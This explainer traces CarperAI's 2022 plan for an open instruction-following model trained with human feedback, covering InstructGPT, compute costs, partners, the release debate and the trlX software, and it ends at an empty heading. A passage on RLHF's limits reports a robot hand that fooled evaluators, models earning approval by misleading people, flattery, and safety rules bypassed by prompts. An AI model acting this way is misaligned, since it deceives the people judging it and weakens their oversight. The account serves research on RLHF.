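# CarperAI's 2022 plan to release the first open instruction-following model trained with human feedback

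## What an open instruction-following model required in 2022

In October 2022, the artificial intelligence lab CarperAI announced a plan to train a large language model to follow written instructions and let anyone download it. It planned to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had already built models this way, but they either sold access through an online interface or released nothing.

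CarperAI described itself as the newest lab within EleutherAI, while Habib, in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, called it a subsidiary of Stability AI. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server where volunteers aimed to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. By 2022 it had released the Pile, an 886-gigabyte collection of training text, and a series of language models, though it did not incorporate as a non-profit until early 2023. Stability AI was founded in London in 2019 and became famous in August 2022 when it released the image generator Stable Diffusion. By that October it had raised $101 million, and TechTarget reported that it supported EleutherAI's research.

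### Why a base model is awkward to use

GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), is a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict the next word in a large body of text. When given a request, it continues the text, which may or may not involve doing what the request asks. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting words is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task". He told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, that a user who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang. That is a reasonable prediction, because many worksheets contain lists of such requests.

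*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives similar examples. When asked in French to write a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, none of which included a frog. When asked a question about a list in a short program, it produced four multiple-choice options but didn't answer the question.

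Careful prompting could often get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two of the OpenAI researchers competed, with an hour each, to find the opening text that did this best. But ordinary users should not have to do this work, and Long Ouyang told Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, that even a surprising amount of it might not be enough for commercial purposes.

### The three stages of RLHF

OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a family of models built on GPT-3. CarperAI's partners had InstructGPT in mind as their example. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, a data-labelling company that later joined CarperAI's plan. It used a screening test to select people who were good at spotting harmful or sensitive text.

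In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage, people write good answers to sample requests and the base model trains on the pairs. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts, some from its contractors and some from customers. The contractors had to write the earliest ones because users of plain GPT-3 rarely phrased their prompts as instructions. Later prompts came mostly from customers trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. A lab without a product would need another source of prompts.

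Public datasets were a weak substitute for InstructGPT's training data. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN model 78% of the time, and to those of the T0 model 79% of the time. Both collections lean towards tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, whereas about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

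The second stage builds a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers each. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one sitting yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. For each request the reward model trains to minimise this loss, an average over the pairs:

$$
L = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} -\ln \sigma(s_w - s_l)
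$$

Here s_w is the score of the answer the person preferred and s_l is the score of the other one. Both scores come from the reward model, r_θ(x, y), where x is the request and y is the answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ(s_w − s_l) is the model's estimate of the probability that a person would make that choice. If both answers score the same, that probability is one half and the pair contributes a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

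OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters, because training at 175 billion could be unstable. In a test that held out one group of contractors at a time, reward models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors agreed with each other.

In the third stage the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts and needed no new human labels. Each answer y earns

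$$
r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}
$$

where the fraction compares the probability of that answer under the model in training with its probability under the SFT model. The second term is a penalty for drift, and β sets its strength. It is there because the reward model only imitates human judgement. Without a leash, training can find answers that score well and that people would not like.

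Training on customers' requests also made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax". A stronger drift penalty did not fix it, but mixing in updates on the original pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance.

PPO is cumbersome to run because it needs the model in training, a fixed copy of the SFT model, the reward model and a fourth network that estimates future reward. CarperAI built its own training software, trlX, to address this engineering problem. Some simpler methods came after CarperAI made its plan. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes one of them, Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

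### What InstructGPT achieved

OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a result that drew wide attention. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a good prompt. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the 40 contractors who had.

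The findings on truthfulness are more mixed. On tasks that required answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In the March 2022 version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. In the NeurIPS version, they wrote only "more often". The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

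When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when instructed to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. RLHF of this kind made a model more obedient, to harmful instructions as well as harmless ones. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) proposed content filters and misuse monitoring to address this, but anyone releasing such a model for download would lose those safeguards.

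All this took little computing power. Ouyang and colleagues reported that, for their largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second. A lab that had to make its own base model would do nearly all of its computing before using any human feedback.

### What a 70-billion-parameter base model would cost

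Until 2022, the usual approach was to make a base model as large as possible and train it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested this approach with more than 400 training runs. In one series, they fixed a computing budget, trained models of many sizes until each had used it up, and looked for the size with the lowest prediction error. They did this for nine budgets and extrapolated from the results.

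"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", a 2022 DeepMind paper, found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. For ten times the computing, earlier work had recommended a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as much text, whereas the paper recommended increasing both roughly 3.2 times. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same computing budget as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

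That is the origin of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and of the term "Chinchilla-optimal", which Habib applied to the 70-billion-parameter model in the CarperAI plan. The arithmetic for such a model is short. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

$$
6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}
$$

NVIDIA rates its A100, the standard training chip of the time, at a peak of 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that language models use. Real runs don't reach that peak, but Venigalla and Li reported in *Mosaic LLMs* that they regularly got 40% or more of it on clusters of 256 A100s. At 40%, the job needs about 1.3 million GPU-hours, or about 55 days on 1,000 GPUs.

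The estimate assumes that the six-operations rule holds, that a cluster four times larger can sustain 40% of peak, that nothing breaks, and that the first attempt works. It leaves out trial runs and preparing the text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained a 65-billion-parameter model at Meta on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 2,048 A100s for about 21 days, or 1.03 million GPU-hours. They did better than the estimate because their code ran at 49.5% of peak, by the calculation in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023).

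The other run, of Meta's OPT-175B, is less encouraging. *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model, gives 4.3 × 10^23 operations on about 1,000 A100s at 47% of peak speed. At that speed the computation would take 34 days, but the run took 56. Hardware failures and restarts probably explain much of the difference; Venigalla and Li mention that all 1,024 GPUs were once idle for about half an hour. The same proportion of delay would turn 55 days into about three months.

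SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* assumed a price of $1.50 per A100-hour, so 1.3 million hours would cost about $2 million. The article put the theoretical minimum for a model of this size at $1.75 million, while the price from MosaicML, the training company where Venigalla and Li worked, was $2.5 million. Neither figure covers staff or data. The sum was large but affordable for Stability AI.

Getting enough training text was also a problem. Touvron and colleagues drew their 1.4 trillion tokens from about 4.7 terabytes of data. At that ratio, the Pile would have supplied roughly a fifth of what a Chinchilla-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needed.

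The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less exact than its popularity suggests. One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used put the best size for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, or 60 tokens per parameter. They had only two large runs to compare, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later questioned their confidence intervals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Touvron and colleagues made the same point and found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla amount. A smaller model trained for longer was therefore a good option for a release that thousands of outsiders would run on their own hardware.

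### The open base models of 2022

CarperAI could in principle have started instead from a model that someone else had released. EleutherAI had released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and, in February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta had released OPT-175B in May. BLOOM and GLM were also available, but Touvron and colleagues judged that none of OPT, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and GLM was competitive with Chinchilla. OPT-175B's size alone did not help, because the model was trained with too little computing. Meta used nearly three-quarters of the computing that a Chinchilla-style 70-billion-parameter model needs, but by Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate, a model as large as OPT-175B needed about nine times what Meta used.

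Whether an open InstructGPT needed a better base model depended on its purpose. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter result suggests that GPT-J would have been plenty for a model that only had to follow instructions. But OpenAI also thought that RLHF worked by helping to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, and that it could teach few new ones. On that view, an open model that could rival the companies' best had to start from a base model that nobody had yet released.

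## The October 2022 announcement and what it promised

CarperAI announced its plan on Wednesday 19 October 2022. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* reported the plan as Wednesday's news and Stability AI's $101 million funding round as Monday's, and the funding news came out on 17 October. A list of that month's AI news, bleedingedge (2022), files the post under 20 October, probably because its compiler came across it a day late.

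CarperAI promised "a chinchilla-optimal large language model explicitly trained to follow human instructions". It wanted to do for instruction tuning what Stable Diffusion had done for image generation, and it complained that closed models were of little use to most academics, hobbyists and smaller companies. Humanloop, a startup that sold software for adapting language models, published a parallel post by its chief executive, Raza Habib. The two posts share whole passages almost word for word but differ on some facts.

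In one line of its post, CarperAI wrote that the model "was trained" with RLHF, which implies it was already finished. The surrounding text is in the future tense, so this looks like a mistake.

### The partners and their jobs

CarperAI assigned EleutherAI and Multi to train the language model. Scale AI and Humanloop would collect the human feedback. Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of AI models, would host the result and help build demos and evaluation tools. CarperAI did not say who would do the reinforcement learning, but presumably it meant to do that itself, since it had released trlX the week before.

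| | CarperAI's post | Habib's post |
|---|---|---|
| Size | None given | 70 billion parameters |
| Who trains the base model | EleutherAI and Multi | CarperAI |
| Where | Not stated | Stability AI's supercomputer |
| CarperAI's parent | EleutherAI | Stability AI |
| Partners left out | None | EleutherAI and Multi |

The missing size matters because a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would also count as "Chinchilla-optimal". The only firm figure came from Humanloop, which handled the feedback data. CarperAI may have had a number in mind and dropped it. Parekh (2023), in *FW*, reposted an emailed version of the announcement that promised a "chinchilla-optimal parameter; large language model". The phrase reads as if someone had cut a figure from an earlier draft.

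Others compared the planned model to GPT-3. The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3* described a model at GPT-3's level. Humanloop promised a "GPT-3 like model" in tweets preserved in Scrapbox's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences-trained GPT-3 like model*.

The disagreement over CarperAI's parent is easier to explain. Stability AI was paying for much of EleutherAI's work, and some people worked for both. One was Shivanshu Purohit, EleutherAI's head of engineering and a research engineer at Stability AI. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 087*, he recalled that Stability's chief executive had offered in 2022 to fund a range of open-source projects. EleutherAI later gave another account, in which Louis Castricato and others had left to start CarperAI as a separate organisation. Such loose arrangements suit a volunteer community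 better than a training run costing about $2 million, which needs someone to commit the machines. Habib, speaking for one of CarperAI's partners, wrote that the model would train on Stability AI's supercomputer, but CarperAI's own post mentioned Stability AI only in the list of names at the end.

Multi is the least known of the partners. CarperAI called it a new startup that applied language models to "enterprise automation". The emailed version that Parekh reposted adds that Multi's founders came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Research but doesn't name them. The better-known Multi in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires developer collaboration startup Multi* (2024) is almost certainly a different company. A former Dropbox product manager and a former Google engineer founded that one in 2019, and it made video-calling software for programmers.

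### What nobody promised

Neither CarperAI nor Habib gave a release date or named a licence, and "open source" could have meant very different terms. EleutherAI had released GPT-NeoX-20B under a licence that allowed almost any use, whereas the licence for Stable Diffusion prohibited a list of harmful uses. CarperAI and Habib also did not promise to publish the human feedback, which other researchers would have needed to repeat or check the work.

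Some people close to the project thought that releasing a model's weights was not enough. In early 2023, Purohit called Meta's release of its LLaMA models a half-hearted effort because Meta had shared the weights without the training code. CarperAI had at least published trlX, but it did not commit to releasing the code for training the base model.

CarperAI had a public planning page for the project, *instructgpt* (2022), a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub that dates from 10 October, nine days before the announcement. It listed open research questions, and its introductory file had the placeholder title "BigModelName". The repository's permissive MIT licence covers its own contents, not a future model. CarperAI last changed the files on 8 November 2022. Work may have continued elsewhere, since The Decoder reported that the team was also recruiting volunteers through Discord.

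### Was it the first?

In the emailed version, CarperAI called its project "the first open-source 'instruction-tuned' language model". That was wrong, because anyone could already download two instruction-tuned models, T0 (since October 2021) and Tk-Instruct (since April 2022), in versions of up to 11 billion parameters. T0 came from BigScience, a research collaboration that Hugging Face had organised, so one of CarperAI's own partners had already done what CarperAI claimed as new. Google released a third such model, Flan-T5, in the same week as the announcement; bleedingedge lists the release and the announcement under the same day.

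All three learned by supervised fine-tuning, mostly on academic tasks, and not from human preferences. CarperAI and Habib could therefore still make the narrower claim, as both did further down, that this was the first attempt at an open model trained with RLHF.

On a plain reading of those words, OpenAI had already done this. In 2019 it used human feedback to tune GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to summarise text and to continue passages in a given style, such as physically descriptive prose. It published the code, *lm-human-preferences*, with trained reward models and tuned language models, so users could generate text without doing the training themselves. OpenAI had tested that code only on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In 2020 it released code for running models with 1.3 billion parameters, which it had tuned to summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize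 from Human Feedback* (2020) covers the supervised model, the reward model and the model tuned by reinforcement learning, and offers 64,832 human comparisons for download.

These models could not follow instructions in general. A model tuned to summarise Reddit posts could do only that. CarperAI's claim holds if it means the first announced attempt at an open, general-purpose instruction-following model trained with RLHF. It would not hold on size alone, because OpenAI's summarisers had already passed a billion parameters. Being first to announce an attempt matters little if someone else releases the model, as several later projects would claim to have done.

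### Did RLHF "dramatically" reduce the risks?

Both posts name misinformation and social bias as risks of language models and state that RLHF "dramatically reduces these risks". The Decoder repeated the idea in its headline with the phrase "more secure". OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, the best public evidence at the time, doesn't support the claim of a dramatic reduction.

The InstructGPT results hardly support the claim on social bias. InstructGPT showed no improvement there, and by Ouyang and colleagues' measure it became more biased when they told it to be respectful. The measure is how strongly a model prefers one of two paired sentences, such as a stereotype and its opposite. InstructGPT's preferences were stronger, whether or not they were stereotypical.

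Misinformation is a harder case because the word covers both a model's own mistakes and people's use of it to deceive. InstructGPT made fewer mistakes than GPT-3, though its gains on TruthfulQA were "small but significant", and Ouyang and colleagues thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that the automatic scoring had exaggerated them. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that a model which follows instructions better is easier to misuse, including for writing convincing misinformation.

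Even the improvement on toxic language came less from reinforcement learning than the posts imply. When people rated the outputs, the least toxic of OpenAI's models was the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning. That model was also the least liked, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was giving very short or broken answers. The result is therefore weak evidence against RLHF, but it doesn't support a dramatic benefit either.

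One reason for the mixed results is that people sometimes approve of the wrong things. For example, OpenAI reported in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that it had asked people only to make sure that summaries were accurate. They preferred sentences copied whole from the source, and the model learned to copy.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) collects many more such cases. In one, researchers trained a robotic hand on human judgements of flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because from there it appeared to be grasping the object. In another, people given unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

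Casper and colleagues sort these problems by whether better practice within RLHF could address them. They class careless or unrepresentative evaluators as tractable. They class two other problems as fundamental, meaning a bigger budget for feedback would not remove them: people can't judge difficult work well, and a model can earn approval by misleading them. They also list failures in models that companies had already tuned with RLHF and released, including invented facts, leaked private information, flattery of the user's opinions, and safety rules that users could bypass with prompts.

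This survey of failures was published nine months after the announcement and doesn't measure how much worse the same models would have been without RLHF. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much RLHF contributes to flattery, for example. CarperAI could reasonably have written that RLHF makes models more useful and reduces some kinds of error. The stronger wording mattered because neither post mentioned any other safety measure, such as staged access, restrictions on use or testing before release.

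### Reactions and the argument over release

Jack Clark was the most enthusiastic reader of the announcement and also one of the more worried. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 307*, he predicted that CarperAI would probably release "far and away the most capable language model onto the open internet". He reasoned that OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B had been trained on too little text and without human feedback, while CarperAI would combine sufficient text with human feedback. His forecast was sound if the model was large, but CarperAI had not promised a large model.

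Clark thought that researchers would benefit from studying such a model without restrictions. But Clark also compared RLHF models to a machine gun and ordinary ones to a pistol, and expected the potential for misuse to grow accordingly. Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor that kept its own RLHF models private. Others had similar concerns about open releases. The same issue of the newsletter mentions that Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, had written to the National Security Advisor to criticise Stability AI for releasing the weights of its image model.

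Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that open-sourcing was a very effective way to find more testers, and that language models needed a lot of testing. But McKeon-White said such projects also required oversight and administration to keep bad actors from misusing the models.

It is hard to see who could have provided that oversight once people could run the model on their own machines and undo its tuning with further training. Ouyang and colleagues had written in their paper that open release made harmful uses hard to limit without regulation, while keeping models inside a few organisations shut most people out. Access through an interface was a compromise, but it left the provider to decide what everyone else could do with the model.

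EleutherAI had made the case for release while it was still trying to reproduce GPT-3. *Why release a large language model* argued that some safety research, especially into how models work internally, is impossible without the weights. It also argued that secrecy was futile, because any well-funded group could build something similar once OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and it believed those actors would get the technology anyway. But it said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

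The first argument applies well to CarperAI's plan. Outsiders who wanted to know what RLHF does to a model needed one they could inspect and compare with its base model. The strength of the second argument depends on who does the harm. If it comes mainly from governments and well-financed groups, an open InstructGPT would have given them little they couldn't make themselves, since OpenAI had published the method and the tuning was cheap. If it comes from large numbers of people with little money or skill, such as spammers and harassers, a free instruction-following model helps people who could not have built one. EleutherAI gave no evidence for its 99% figure, and its critics had no better numbers.

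Purohit's reasons had more to do with power, and didn't depend on RLHF making a model safe. Purohit objected to a couple of organisations being able to keep such an important technology to themselves, and pointed out that a startup built on OpenAI's interface could fail overnight if OpenAI changed its rules.

CarperAI and Habib promised a model that would follow instructions, but did not mention any that it should refuse. RLHF can train a model to refuse harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues had not done this with InstructGPT, but they noted that their method allowed it. Someone would have to pay for the extra work. Interconnects' 2023 essay *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* argues that most companies make their models harmless to protect their reputations, and it leaves open who would pay for this work on a fully open model.

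## Collecting feedback data and building the training software

CarperAI left few public traces of work on the promised model. It last changed its *instructgpt* repository less than three weeks after the announcement. The repository held under six kilobytes of files, mainly questions about how OpenAI had built InstructGPT. Ecosyste.ms, a service that catalogues open-source code, preserves three of them.

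One question was about the pretraining text that OpenAI had mixed into the reinforcement learning stage to protect the model's other abilities. CarperAI wanted to know why OpenAI had given that text a weight of 27.8, and how often people preferred the resulting model to one trained without it. CarperAI also asked how large and how noisy the two kinds of update were, and how much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written answers mattered. A lab that could skip SFT would not have to pay people to write thousands of answers.

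Five people filed 27 items on the repository's task list, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / carperai / instructgpt issue stats*. The items received about eight comments in all, an average of 0.3 each. The team may have discussed them on Discord instead.

EleutherAI wrote that Louis Castricato, who set out to build CarperAI in spring 2022, had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers within about eight months. Its list of the lab's releases included two software libraries, trlX and OpenELM, but no model.

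### CHEESE, a tool for gathering feedback

CarperAI also had its own tool for collecting human judgements, the Coadaptive Harness for Effective Evaluation, Steering, & Enhancement, or CHEESE. A researcher supplies a dataset and writes a small web page where people see each item and record a judgement. The software gives each labeller a login, sends them items and saves their answers to a results file.

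CHEESE's *Custom Tasks in Gradio* works through an example with two sentences about a goose that goes to the store, happy in one and sad in the other. A person labels each sentence as positive or negative. The researcher can then add a model that labels each sentence after the person does, before it reaches the results file, and compare the model's labels with the human ones.

CarperAI meant CHEESE to support setups, described in its *FAQ*, in which people give feedback in real time while a model trains. OpenAI had used no new human labels during the reinforcement learning stage. As RLHF changes a model, its answers drift away from those the reward model was trained to score, and new labels could correct for that. However, expensive GPUs may sit idle while people read. CarperAI also hoped that a second model would one day help people give feedback.

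The CHEESE repository dates from January 2022, nine months before the announcement, and Ecosyste.ms lists its last change as 1 March 2023. In the ready-made example in its instructions, people choose between two images. There is no sign that CarperAI used the tool to gather feedback for an instruction-following model, though it recommended CHEESE to trlX users.

### Whether the partners delivered any data

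CHEESE did not include labellers or requests for a model to answer. Scale AI and Humanloop had promised to help collect the feedback, but there is no public record of either company delivering any for this model, and the partnership does not seem to have released a dataset.

They may have collected some feedback data privately. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who had written about RLHF for Hugging Face, interviewed Castricato in early 2024 in *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, published by Interconnects. Lambert did not ask about CarperAI's work for private companies, because non-disclosure agreements covered it. Neither mentioned feedback from Scale AI or Humanloop for the promised model.

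In its published experiments, CarperAI trained on human judgements that other labs had collected. *Implementing RLHF*, an early 2023 Weights & Biases tutorial on trlX, used "CarperAI/openai_summarize_comparisons", a reformatted copy of OpenAI's data in which paid labellers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) used the same comparisons in *trlX*, the main paper on CarperAI's software, along with a collection from Anthropic in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers from an AI assistant. A year after the announcement, they still named a lack of open datasets as one of the obstacles to academic research on RLHF.

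More human data would probably have helped. In their tests on Anthropic's data, the reward model's accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points for every additional 10,000 comparisons. They also tried two cheap substitutes for human judgement. One was to have text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI sold through its API, choose the better of two answers. It agreed with the human choice at most 64% of the time, compared with 71% for their own reward model and 50% for guessing.

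The other substitute was to assume that a bigger model's answer is always better than a smaller one's. A reward model trained on that assumption learned to pick the bigger model's answer more than 90% of the time, but it matched human choices only 61% of the time, because a model's size is only loosely related to which answer people prefer.

### Why PPO needs so much memory

Most of CarperAI's visible effort went into trlX. In October 2022, Clark noted that the software could train models with up to 20 billion parameters. That was less than a third of the size Humanloop had announced. By early 2023 the limit was 30 billion, and in December 2023 Havrilla and colleagues put it at 70 billion or more.

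Memory is the first obstacle to scaling up. Of the four networks that PPO uses, the one that estimates future reward can share layers with the model in training. Havrilla and colleagues therefore counted three copies: the model in training, its fixed reference copy and a reward model of similar size. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take

$$
3 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 420 \text{ GB}
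$$

An A100 holds at most 80 GB, so the 420 GB would require six of them before training starts. Adam, the usual optimizer, then keeps two running averages for every parameter it adjusts, which add 560 GB at four bytes each. A lab can save memory by using a smaller reward model, as OpenAI did with one of 6 billion parameters. That would reduce the 420 GB to 292 GB but leave Adam's 560 GB unchanged.

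trlX saves memory partly by freezing the model's lower layers. Frozen layers stay identical in the model and its reference copy, so the two can share one set, and the Adam optimizer stores no averages for them. Freezing half the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model would save 70 GB of reference weights and 280 GB of averages. CarperAI took the design, known as Hydra, from DeepMind.

Havrilla and colleagues tested it on models from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, which they trained to write text with a positive sentiment. They could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward a model reached. This saved nearly half the memory for the larger models. Freezing all but two layers lowered the reward somewhat, especially for the larger models.

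Low-rank adapters (LoRA) save memory differently. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$
W' = W + BA
$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, which leaves 8,192 numbers to train. Higher ranks use more columns and rows. In the sentiment test, rank 1 was enough to reach the maximum reward. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, this meant training 0.03% of the parameters and using a third of the memory. But writing cheerful text is an easy task, and a harder one may need a higher rank.

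### Learning from a fixed set of answers

PPO takes time as well as memory, because the model has to keep writing new answers during training. Havrilla and colleagues found that this could take up to ten times as long as the update that followed. Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) avoids the problem by learning offline from existing answers. Answers that people preferred get a reward of +1, and those they rejected get −1. ILQL learns to estimate the reward each possible next word will lead to, and when the model writes, it uses these estimates to raise the probability of words with higher expected rewards.

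The method doesn't need a reward model. Havrilla and colleagues tried using one to supply finer-grained rewards, but the plain +1 and −1 worked better. They suspected that the reward model added noise by sometimes scoring the rejected answer higher.

ILQL also needed little compute, and adapters reduced it further. On Anthropic's data, a 20-billion-parameter model took 156 minutes on 32 GPUs to reach its best reward. With adapters on its last eight layers, it reached almost the same reward in 28 minutes on 16 GPUs, about one-eleventh of the GPU time.

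Castricato told Interconnects that ILQL could have become the standard method if it had appeared a week after ChatGPT. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which also learns from existing comparisons, became the standard in 2023 instead. He admitted that DPO was simpler and that ILQL had some stability problems.

### Testing the software on summaries and conversations

Havrilla and colleagues checked trlX by repeating two well-known experiments with open models of up to 20 billion parameters. For summarization, they fine-tuned models on about 130,000 Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries, then trained a reward model on OpenAI's comparisons and ran PPO. Human annotators preferred the PPO model's summaries to those of an SFT model of the same size more than 70% of the time, at both 6 and 20 billion parameters. ILQL did slightly worse than PPO. Its summaries were shorter than the SFT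 model's, but people often preferred them because they covered the key points better.

However, the PPO model scored slightly worse than the SFT model on ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one.

The conversation experiment was closer to what CarperAI had promised. Its reward model, trained on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, picked the answer people preferred 72% of the time (71% in the paper's appendix). That is close to the accuracy of OpenAI's reward models on labellers whose judgments were not in the training data, though the two were tested on different data.

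CarperAI had no customers whose requests it could use for training. Havrilla and colleagues therefore gave examples from Anthropic's data to text-davinci-003, one of the closed models the project was meant to replace, and used it to generate more than 150,000 requests. They discarded implausible ones using GPT-NeoX-20B and then removed near-duplicates, which left about 60,000. They used text-davinci-003 again to extend these into two-turn conversations, for about 120,000 samples in all. Adding Anthropic's prompts brought the total to 200,000.

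The annotators preferred the PPO model to an SFT model of the same size at least 60% of the time, at every size from 160 million parameters up. ILQL also met this threshold. Havrilla and colleagues did not name the annotators or say who employed them. They used the annotators' judgements only to evaluate the finished models, so this work is not evidence that Scale AI or Humanloop delivered training data.

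If a user had asked for something harmful, annotators were instructed to ignore harm when choosing the more helpful answer and to rate it separately. The win rates therefore measure how well the models did what users asked, and provide little evidence for or against CarperAI's claim that RLHF dramatically reduces risks.

Beating an SFT model of the same size is also a modest test. Passing it shows that the reinforcement learning in trlX worked, but not that the models could compete with InstructGPT.

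### Could a lab skip supervised fine-tuning?

The experiments partly answer the question about SFT in the repository. Havrilla and colleagues applied PPO directly to some base models. This worked at 6 and 20 billion parameters, but smaller models could not learn to raise their reward without SFT first. They also gave the models standard tests, including LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

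| Percentage correct | LAMBADA, 6.9B | TriviaQA, 6.9B | LAMBADA, 20B | TriviaQA, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.4 | 15.1 | 72.0 | 25.9 |
| SFT | 39.8 | 2.7 | 50.5 | 4.1 |
| SFT, then PPO | 40.9 | 3.0 | 52.9 | 3.7 |
| PPO without SFT | 60.5 | 14.9 | 61.8 | 22.7 |
| ILQL | 55.7 | 14.9 | 70.9 | 25.1 |

Havrilla and colleagues found that the "alignment tax", the drop in benchmark performance after alignment training, comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning and not from reinforcement learning. They called the effect of reinforcement learning alone negligible, which slightly understates it, since the 20-billion-parameter model lost ten points on LAMBADA.

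These results don't establish that a large model can do without SFT. CarperAI had asked about answers written by people, but the SFT answers in this experiment came from language models. The drop on TriviaQA is so steep that the training settings may be partly responsible. The human comparisons also left out the models that skipped SFT, so nobody knows whether people would have liked them.

The evidence here favors ILQL, which kept nearly all of the base model's knowledge and still beat the SFT model in the human comparisons. Havrilla and colleagues mentioned mixing in pretraining text, the step to which the weight of 27.8 applies, as a possible remedy for lost knowledge, but they did not test it.

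### Scaling to 70 billion parameters

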